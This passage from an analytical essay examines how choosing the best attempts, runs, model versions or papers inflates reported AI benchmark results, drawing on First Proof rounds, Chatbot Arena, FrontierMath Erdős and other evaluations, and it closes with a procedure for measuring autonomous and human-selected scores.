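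*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* comes closer to measuring what a selector needs, because 11 of its 21 proofs are valid and it judges each proof as a whole. The table compares average results over three trials for the strict method described earlier and three simpler ones.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
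| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 checks one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 spells out and justifies every step | 8 | 10 |

The last two methods each classified 18 proofs correctly. The strictest would probably make the better selector, because it approved none of the ten invalid proofs. But ten proofs are too few to show that it never approves an invalid one. A method that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten.

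Another result makes the comparison harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when the researcher simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". The paper suggests that Gemini may have learned from First Proof material on the internet. Gemini may also just be a better checker, and this test can't distinguish the two explanations because the proofs have been public for months. For the main comparison, the researcher searched the logs for signs that the model had seen such material and repeated any run that contained them, but this check couldn't detect what the model had learned in training.

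### The person's choice and the system's choice

When people pick the best of several attempts, some of the rise in the score would have happened anyway if the system had chosen for itself. What the people added is

human advantage = score with the person's choice − score with the system's choice

where both choose from the same attempts and the same grader marks the results. If a system scores 30% with one attempt, 50% when it picks from five and 55% when an expert picks from the same five, selection has raised the score by 25 points, but the expert is responsible for only 5 of them. The difference can also be negative, since a tired or hurried expert may choose worse than a good checker.

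None of the studies described here measured this difference directly, and no published study appears to have. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had people recheck the judge's apparent mistakes, but nobody independently picked from the ten attempts. A perfect selector would have scored about 79% and the judge scored 69.9%, so a person could have added at most about 9 or 10 points by the scripts' verdicts.

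They also had a stronger model select among a weaker model's attempts. Qwen3-VL-30B, an openly available model, averaged 33.3% over ten runs. The score rose to 40.9% when the same model described and judged its own attempts, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both jobs. The better selector added nearly 11 points with the same attempts. A human expert could add as much to a system that judges its own work poorly, and much less to one that already checks its answers well.

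For First Proof, the closest case to a direct comparison of human and automated selection is DeepMind's pair of proofs for Problem 7. The team and its Gemini review prompt both favoured the sound proof, so human choice added nothing over that selector. Another selector might have given a different result. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, all three simpler methods accepted the flawed proof, and the paper lists the sound one among the valid proofs that such methods rejected. The strictest method accepted neither, so a harness using it would have had to guess or return no answer. On these two proofs, human selection could therefore add anywhere from zero to one solved problem, depending on the automated selector it is compared with.

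## Best results picked across runs, model versions and submissions

In all the cases so far, the selector chose an answer to one problem or a step towards it. Evaluators can also choose among larger units, such as complete benchmark runs, model versions or papers to submit for review. Some of these choices take no expertise, because evaluators can wait for the scores and publish the highest.

### The best run of a benchmark

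Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on software repair tasks, recording 60,000 attempts. Each set-up stayed the same across its ten runs, but its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation.

In the R2E-Gym harness, at the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with runs ranging from 31.6% to 37.0%, and Devstral-2 averaged 34.9%. If DeepSWE-preview's developer published its best run and Devstral-2's developer published a typical one, DeepSWE-preview would look two points better even though its average is half a point lower.

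The scores from repeated runs roughly followed a normal distribution. Under that distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five is 1.16 above and the best of ten is 1.54 above. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, so the best score would overstate the mean by about 0.8, 1.7 and 2.3 points. A developer who runs the old agent once and the new one ten times, then publishes the new one's best score, will on average report an improvement of about 2.3 points even if the two agents are identical.

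Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise even when each agent was run only once. But a single run is about as likely to score too low as too high, so these errors partly cancel out over many papers. If developers publish their best runs, nearly all the errors make scores too high, and the field seems to advance.

A leaderboard's top score can be inflated even if nobody picks a run. If 20 teams each enter one run of equally good agents, the top entry will on average be about 2.8 points above the agents' true score. The record will keep rising as more such teams enter.

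Choosing the best whole run raises the score less than choosing the best attempt at each problem, especially on a large benchmark. The table compares the earlier hypothetical ten-problem benchmark with a 500-problem benchmark that has the same mix of problems.

| What the evaluators report | Ten problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 36% | 36% |
| The best of five whole runs | 47% | 38% |
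| The best of five attempts at each problem | 55% | 55% |

When a benchmark has 500 problems, good and bad luck largely cancel out within each run, so the runs have similar scores. With only ten problems, luck changes the score more from run to run, and publishing the best run adds about one solved problem.

Readers can't tell from a published score whether it came from the only run or the best of ten. Bjarnason and colleagues found that papers too rarely state the number of runs. They also calculated how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, while one run of each may be enough to detect a ten-point improvement.

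### The best version of a model

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model that are good at slightly different things, and a public leaderboard can help them choose which one to release. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes, excluding ties.

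*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could enter unreleased versions under anonymous names, see how each one scored and publish only one score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few votes.

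The highest-scoring version may be the best one, or it may have been lucky with its voters. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of σ. The highest of n measured scores will then exceed the average by

m × √(τ² + σ²)

where m is the multiplier used above for runs, about 2.0 when n is 27. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

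With σ = 10, roughly the error in Cohere's own tests, the best of 27 identical versions will beat the average by about 20 points, entirely by luck. If the versions differ in true ability, with τ = 20, the best will lead by about 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. The published score is therefore less misleading when the versions really differ.

Singh and colleagues simulated this for a family of models with an average score of 1200. They report that testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. By the formula, these figures imply total spreads of about 27 and 65 points, so they can't come from the same assumptions. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. That is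 a good reason to disregard the size of the simulated gain, but the highest score will be above the average with any spread.

LMArena put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of votes, but it can move a model up several places if many models have similar scores.

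Cohere also tried this on the real leaderboard. It entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site, and they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. The difference was noise, but a developer who can publish the 1069 and drop the 1052 still benefits from it. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

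LMArena also argued that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could do such testing, and that helping developers find their best version is good. Users benefit if the developer releases that version. The part of the score due to luck is largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention, and shrinks as new people vote. If the old votes still count, an overstatement of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 after 3,000 more and to 1 after 30,000 more.

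New votes correct the score only if people vote on the publicly available version. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version separately.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. The site, now called Arena, has done neither. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. But Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. It originally promised to do this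 only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a model appears on Arena shortly before its general release, they must confirm in writing that it is the one they will release.

These rules deal with much of the luck in the published score and with undisclosed substitutions like Meta's, but they don't require anyone to disclose how many versions the developer tried.

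### The best papers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist-v2, a system that takes a broad topic, comes up with a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The company announced in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that one of the three papers it had submitted from the system had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

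*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team arrived at those three. The system first proposed about 20 ideas, then about 20 more after the team changed its instructions to favour practical applications. The team picked three of these 40 or so ideas. The system ran the whole research process several times for each one, producing a manuscript each time, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Their account of the selection doesn't give the number of runs per idea.

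The workshop received 43 submissions. Its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which averaged above the acceptance threshold. The other two papers scored below it. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. They could in theory have rejected it, but *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

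Nobody edited the manuscripts, and both papers describe them as the system's own work. Lu and colleagues argue that without human filtering the system would still have produced the same manuscripts, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a good defence of the claim that the AI wrote the manuscripts, although the change of instructions did influence which ideas it had. But it doesn't establish that the system's success rate is one in three, because someone who ran the system once on an idea would get whatever manuscript came out.

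Yamada and colleagues write that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so". One success is consistent with a very low success rate. If the system had made five manuscripts for each of the three ideas, each with a 10% chance of passing, there would have been a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 was good enough, and a perfect selector would have submitted it. The standard was also fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Three papers that each had a 70% chance of acceptance would include at least one success 97% of the time.

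Lu and colleagues considered the code as well as the text when selecting papers. Their three criteria were whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly carried out the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Checking the code was especially valuable because the system often implemented its ideas incorrectly, which a user without the expertise to check would have missed. Even so, when the team examined the code behind the successful paper, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable.

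The system has an automated reviewer that could have chosen the manuscripts instead of humans. On 2025 conference papers, it approved 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. Under the earlier approve-or-reject model, a selector with these rates can raise the odds of picking a good paper by a factor of at most 1.6, however many manuscripts it has to choose from. Its rates may differ on AI-written workshop papers, but these figures suggest that human selection helped considerably.

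### Solved problems and the cost of the failures

Developers can also try many problems and report only the ones their system solved. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* says of the ten results that "the missing number is the denominator". Ten solutions from 12 problems would be far more impressive than ten from 1,000. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, what the failures cost or how much guidance people had given the model.

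*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, selected 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially hard and interesting. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a program can check, as Coq did for Aria.

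*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, scoring 3%, and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once.

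| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model solved problems 74 and 126 in the benchmark run and every other time it tried them, so its score of two was not a lucky result. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the rise from two to five may be due more to larger budgets than to repeated tries. Epoch AI also changed the set-up between attempts, and it isn't possible to separate these effects using the data.

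The five solved problems can't be reported as a pass@k score either, because the number of attempts varied by problem. GPT-6 Astra tried most of the remaining problems two to five times, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them.

Those failures account for most of the cost. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional problems cost more than $65,000 each. Reporting only that the model solved Problem 548 for $363 would greatly understate the cost of getting such a result.

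Epoch AI repeatedly says that the additional attempts don't count towards the model's score, which remains 3%. It reports them because a solution is mathematically interesting however it was obtained. According to the benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The page lists these solutions separately from those found in benchmark runs and in Epoch AI's other attempts. The combined tally shows which problems are no longer open, but it isn't any one system's score.

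### A best result with its denominator

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains a record of the same kind. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover, and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it.

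The institute also reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so it might succeed more often with a higher one.

A reader can calculate other measures from these numbers. The estimated pass@1 is 30%, and the pass@k estimator gives a 92% chance that at least one of five attempts would produce a complete attack. With only ten attempts, the true success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

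For an attacker who needs to succeed only once, the chance of at least one success in several attempts matters more than the average. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. On a defended network, a failed first attempt could alert the security team and make the next one less likely to succeed, so the 92% applies only to networks without active defenders.

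## Tests run by the organisers: First Proof's second and third rounds

In First Proof's second round, held in May and June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every test themselves because they had decided this was the only way to be sure about prompts and human involvement. Each developer handed over its code or prompt beforehand and could not choose which answers went to the referees.

### One answer per problem

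The organisers tested three harnesses from university teams. They also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, giving it the same short instructions with every problem. They copied each system's code to a newly rented server, along with a file of ten unpublished research problems, and started the program. It had 24 hours to produce one solution of up to 12 pages for each problem. The rules allowed no further interaction, including requests to clarify a step or try another approach. The organisers later published the solutions with the logs, the referee reports and the harnesses' source code.

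Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Correcting an error counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to do it without checking the correction themselves. Referees could not fail a correct solution that they could understand for poor writing or missing citations. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

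| System | Team | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zürich, Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 (one left blank) | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's cost excludes Problem 6, for which it returned no answer. Momus's logs recorded only the number of tokens, so the organisers estimated its cost from Google's list prices.

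### Choosing inside the harness

These rules prevented people from choosing among attempts but still allowed the system to do so. They set no limit on tokens, so in an autonomous run a harness could generate many attempts at a problem, compare them and submit one.

The costs give some idea of how much extra work the harnesses did. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, and the Moonshot Harness cost 41 times as much. The Moonshot Harness passed the same five problems as the model alone. ProofCouncil passed Problems 3 and 5, which the model alone failed.

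ProofCouncil cost $215 to run on the four problems that both it and the bare model passed, and about $2,970 on the five that the bare model failed. It passed two of those five, so the total works out to nearly $1,500 per additional pass. The most expensive problem was the fourth, at $951, for which it submitted a result clearly identified as partial.

The extra spending did produce a success on Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. It took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. It is unclear from the verdict alone whether ProofCouncil found this proof by choosing among attempts, by repairing a draft or with the help of the other models it called. For the same total cost, the organisers could have run the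 bare model 27 times. One of those runs might also have solved Problem 5, but a person or an automated system would have had to identify the correct proof.

### Seven problems, but no system that solved seven

Abouzaid and colleagues report that at least one of the four systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed six of these seven, Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the Moonshot Harness passed the remaining one, Problem 6.

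A union over systems works like pass@k, with each system supplying one attempt. It assumes a perfect selector, which here was the referees, since nobody knew which solutions to count until the referees had read all 39. Someone who paid about $9,100 to run all four systems would have received 17 solutions that passed and 22 that didn't. Picking one submitted solution at random for each problem would have given 4.4 passes on average.

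Adding more systems can raise the number of problems that at least one system passed, but can never lower it, however bad their other answers are. Momus passed only Problem 7, which every other system also passed. Its nine rejected solutions left the total at seven, although they would have made it harder for a real user to choose among the answers.

The best individual score is six, but Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported the best system's result as "six or seven". The uncertainty comes from the answer that ProofCouncil never delivered.

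### Choices the organisers still made

When ProofCouncil called OpenAI's model on Problem 6, the service kept returning errors past the harness's time limit, and the organisers left the answer blank. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, which the organisers mention in a note on running times.

A retry after a technical failure isn't selection by quality, provided nobody has seen an answer. It can still raise a score, and here only ChatGPT benefited. If ChatGPT's first call also failed for technical reasons, a ban on retries would have given ProofCouncil six problems and ChatGPT four. Retrying both would probably have given them seven and five. The organisers think ProofCouncil could plausibly have earned a flawless rating on Problem 6, because it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. Either rule would have put ProofCouncil two problems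 ahead, rather than one as in the published verdicts.

Six is the better figure for how ProofCouncil performs unattended, because ordinary users run into server errors too. As a measure of mathematical ability, it is probably one too low. Faults may have affected Momus more, since its team reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or similar fault that corrupted the run. Each system had only one run, so the organisers could not average out such faults.

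The organisers also screened candidate problems by giving them to several existing models with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the test. Such screening lowers scores compared with a random sample of research problems, especially for systems built on the screening models. These models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Momus's main model, but not ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because the organisers could not use it under terms that stopped the provider from keeping the problems.

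The effect was probably modest. Screening eliminated two candidates, both because a model had found a result in the literature that made the problem easy. If the organisers had kept both and ProofCouncil had solved them, its score would have been 8 out of 12, seven percentage points higher.

Admitting only publicly available models could lower the best score but not raise it, since companies may have stronger unreleased systems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Google's Aletheia and the unreleased version of Claude Mythos were missing. The rule makes the results more useful to mathematicians, who could have used the same models at the time, but less useful for judging what the best AI could do in June 2026.

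Grading also left some room for judgement. The editorial board knew which system had written each solution, which could have biased its verdicts in either direction. Readers can check for such bias in the published reports. The referees mostly agreed with one another, so the board seldom had much to decide.

The referees' own judgement mattered more on Problem 3. The problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted sums of random zeros and ones holds, and nobody knows the complete answer. The human authors had proved the inequality for p up to 10^−46 by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family of values, 2/k with k at least 6. It also showed that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and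 new, and called for minor revisions. If they had required the human authors' result, ProofCouncil would have passed five problems, the same number as the bare model.

### The third round

In the third round, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. Each system again had 24 hours, with no human input, and thirty reviewers graded the anonymised solutions.

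The reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately, so a correct proof with bad citations no longer had to be grouped with a proof that had a small error. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, and that an answer counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. A blank scored zero. The totals for MerLean and Siege in the table below come from the same paper, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

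| System | Main models | Answers submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra at $36, and solved two more problems. The reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's, but they gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative scores for exposition.

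MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. A harness can lose good answers by selecting badly among attempts or by passing work to a weaker model, though the difference may also be due to chance. The result is a reason not to assume that a harness will score at least as well as the model it is built on.

Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

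Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but as in the second round, no single system matched the combined score.

### When a blank is worth more than an answer

First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong proof. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that attempts ten problems and gets five right would score 0, the same as if it had submitted nothing.

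| What the system submits | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten proofs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All but four wrong proofs and one correct one | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Five proofs at random, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

If only correct answers counted, the system would do best to submit everything. Under negative marking, it gains three points by withholding most of its wrong proofs, even though it also withholds a correct one. Withholding proofs at random does not raise the score, so the gain comes from identifying which proofs are wrong.

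A proof with probability q of being correct adds q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, to the expected total. The system should therefore submit it only if q is above one half. If a wrong proof lost only half a point, the threshold would fall to one third.

This kind of marking can also make extra attempts harmful, as in the earlier example, where a fallible selector's wrong answers increased faster than its correct ones.

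Siege left Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 blank. If each correct answer scored exactly 1 and each wrong answer −1, Siege would total 1, with three correct and two wrong, and MerLean would total −2, with four correct and six wrong. ProofCouncil would total 8, GPT-6 Astra 4 and Humanize −10. These totals are only illustrative, because the real scores are averages of the reviewers' marks and can fall anywhere on the scale. But they show how Siege could finish ahead of a system that solved more problems.

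Even so, Siege was not especially reliable. Three of its five answers were correct, a lower share than GPT-6 Astra, which answered everything. Submitting the other five would have raised Siege's illustrative total only if at least three of them had been correct.

A company that grades its own system can drop doubtful proofs before publishing its results, with experts helping it decide which. In First Proof's test, the software had to make that decision, and the published results show the five problems Siege left blank. But the headline figures of nine and seven out of ten count only correct answers, so a system gets no credit for leaving a problem blank.

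### Why the rounds cannot be pooled

ProofCouncil's two results add up to 15 out of 20, but no version of ProofCouncil achieved that rate. Between the two tests, its main model changed from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra Pro, and the other models it called also changed. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should assess a particular version of the whole workflow, including its tools, resources and any human interventions. By that standard, the two results belong to different systems.

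The grading also changed between rounds. A verdict of "minor revisions" in June is not equivalent to an average correctness score of 0.5 in October. The first round had no common grading, and companies could choose among attempts, so adding its totals of five and six to the later ones would make even less sense.

The problems also varied in difficulty, and nobody has a scale for comparing results across them. The organisers limited the human proofs to five pages in the first round, eight in the second and 12 in the third. Longer proofs may mean harder problems, but length is a rough guide, and the time a problem took its authors is not much better. In the second round, two systems almost flawlessly solved Problem 6, which had taken its two authors four to five months of serious work. All four systems solved Problem 7, whose authors had found their answer within a few hours, but none made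 substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken about two weeks of part-time work.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. That is correct for OpenAI's model, which went from five to seven. But by the published verdicts, ProofCouncil solved three more. Its increase is two only if the June total includes Problem 6, which ProofCouncil didn't answer.

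The change from five to seven could also be luck. If 12 successes were spread at random over two sets of ten equally hard problems, the sets would differ by at least two successes about 65% of the time. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is much better at mathematics than its predecessor, though it may well be.

Later results on the published problems don't belong in the same table either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the Moonshot Harness, built a newer harness called Ansatz and recorded a pass on all ten second-round problems. But nine of those passes were graded by a model, and the tenth was for a partial result on Problem 3. The total also includes searches that the team continued after earlier ones had ended. The Moonshot Harness's five passes came from one run that outsiders started and outside experts graded. The difference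 between five and ten therefore reflects changes in the grading and the number of chances as well as the change of system.

### What it costs to find the right proof

Finding referees for the second round took several batches of invitations. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. If they worked both days in full, grading took 60 person-days, or about one and a half per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so each report took roughly half to three quarters of a day. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its solutions for about $12 each.

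Choosing the best of several research proofs by hand takes similar work. Five ChatGPT attempts at each of the ten problems would have cost under $600. At the referees' pace, reading all 50 once would take between 25 and 40 working days, and no one person would have the expertise for every field. A selector could work faster than the referees by stopping at the first fatal error and skipping the written report, as well as the assessments of novelty and exposition that the referees had to make.

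Some proofs are easy to discard. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to one of the problem author's papers, but the paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. On Problem 8, Momus tried to prove a false statement, and the referees rejected its solution right away.

Problem 5 shows which part of selection takes time. The Moonshot Harness and Momus both described their solutions as incomplete, so even a non-specialist could have set them aside. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both presented their proofs as complete. ChatGPT relied on a published theorem but misquoted it, stating that a property held everywhere when the theorem guaranteed it only almost everywhere, a weaker condition that allows exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Choosing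 correctly between the two proofs would have raised the score by one problem, but it required someone who knew the theorem.

Other solutions were hard to judge even for specialists. The referees spent a long time on a missing step in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8. They thought the step was probably true but could not find a quick way to prove it, and they debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10.

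Abouzaid had already said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round taught the organisers "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results". In the third round, in October, thirty reviewers again took two days to assess the 45 solutions. By then, a solution from GPT-6 Astra cost about $3.60.

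## How to compare a selected result with an autonomous one

Two systems can have the same score even though one leaves its users with most of the work, because checking a research proof can take far more effort than generating one. A fair comparison has to start with what each score is supposed to measure.

### Which claim each number supports

| Claim | Score that supports it | What readers also need |
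|---|---|---|
| The system can produce a correct answer | A verified success, or the perfect-selector score | The number of attempts and their total cost |
| A user who asks once gets a correct answer | Pass@1, or the score of the system's own pick | The computing cost per problem |
| A person and the system together get a correct answer | The score of the person's pick | The person's expertise and hours |

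Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one in a web app and one in Epoch AI's usual harness. The model solved six problems in each run, eight in at least one run, and therefore four in both. The same set of answers gives a score of 13% for a single run, 17% if a perfect selector picks the better of the two attempts at each problem, and 8% for a user who needs the right answer every time.

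If a system can decline to answer, its results should include both the share of questions it answered and the share of those answers that were correct. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, and that more than 82% of its answers were correct. Users need the first figure to know how often they will get an answer and the second to judge how far to trust it.

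The third claim in the table is about a team, so measuring it properly also requires the person's score without the system. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson have proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. *CentaurEval* (2025) takes a similar approach to coding, with tasks meant to require collaboration and a study of 45 people using AI tools. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Agents That Matter* that such results depend on the skill of the people involved. They also cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Feedback is help rather than selection, so anyone reporting a joint score needs to state whether people helped the system or selected among its attempts.

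### When a selected result is the right one to report

A correct proof of an open conjecture is still correct if 500 earlier attempts failed. A mathematician who needs the theorem has little reason to care about the success rate, and it would be absurd to withhold the proof because a person selected it from many attempts.

A few successes are a poor measure of general ability, and Feng and colleagues point out that public forums mostly report successes. To get a fuller picture, they ran Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and experts could reach a definite verdict on 200 of them.

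| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

The 13 good answers are under 2% of the problems tried. Nine were for problems already solved in the literature, and two solved only part of a problem. The other two were complete and, as far as the team could tell, new. Announcing only those two would have been accurate, but readers could have learned almost nothing from it about how the system would do on the next open problem.

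Safety testing is another good reason to look at the best attempt. The perfect-selector score is the right one here, because a hand-picked score is too low if people overlook a correct attempt.

Even a perfect-selector score covers only the models and attempts that went into it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every available run of every model and found that 57% of the problems had at least one correct answer. GPT-5 alone remained below 50% over 32 runs. Epoch AI estimated, partly by guesswork, that the pooled score would stay below 70% even if all the models were run indefinitely. The estimate was for the models of the time, so a safety case built on it would need revising with every stronger release.

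Selection also matters less when users can easily run the same check as the evaluators. Formal proofs come closest to this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Lean's yes-or-no verdict removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Aletheia gave 50 answers to unintended readings of problems. Those answers were in ordinary prose, but they show how often the mathematician's check could matter.

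### A procedure that measures both

Evaluators can measure autonomous performance and human selection in the same test:

1. Freeze the system, then fix the number of attempts per problem, the budget for each attempt and the rule for retries.
2. Make all the attempts and keep every one with its log, including crashes and blank answers.
3. Let the system pick one attempt per problem. Separately, have a person pick one from the same set, without seeing the system's choice or any grader's verdict, and record the time this takes.
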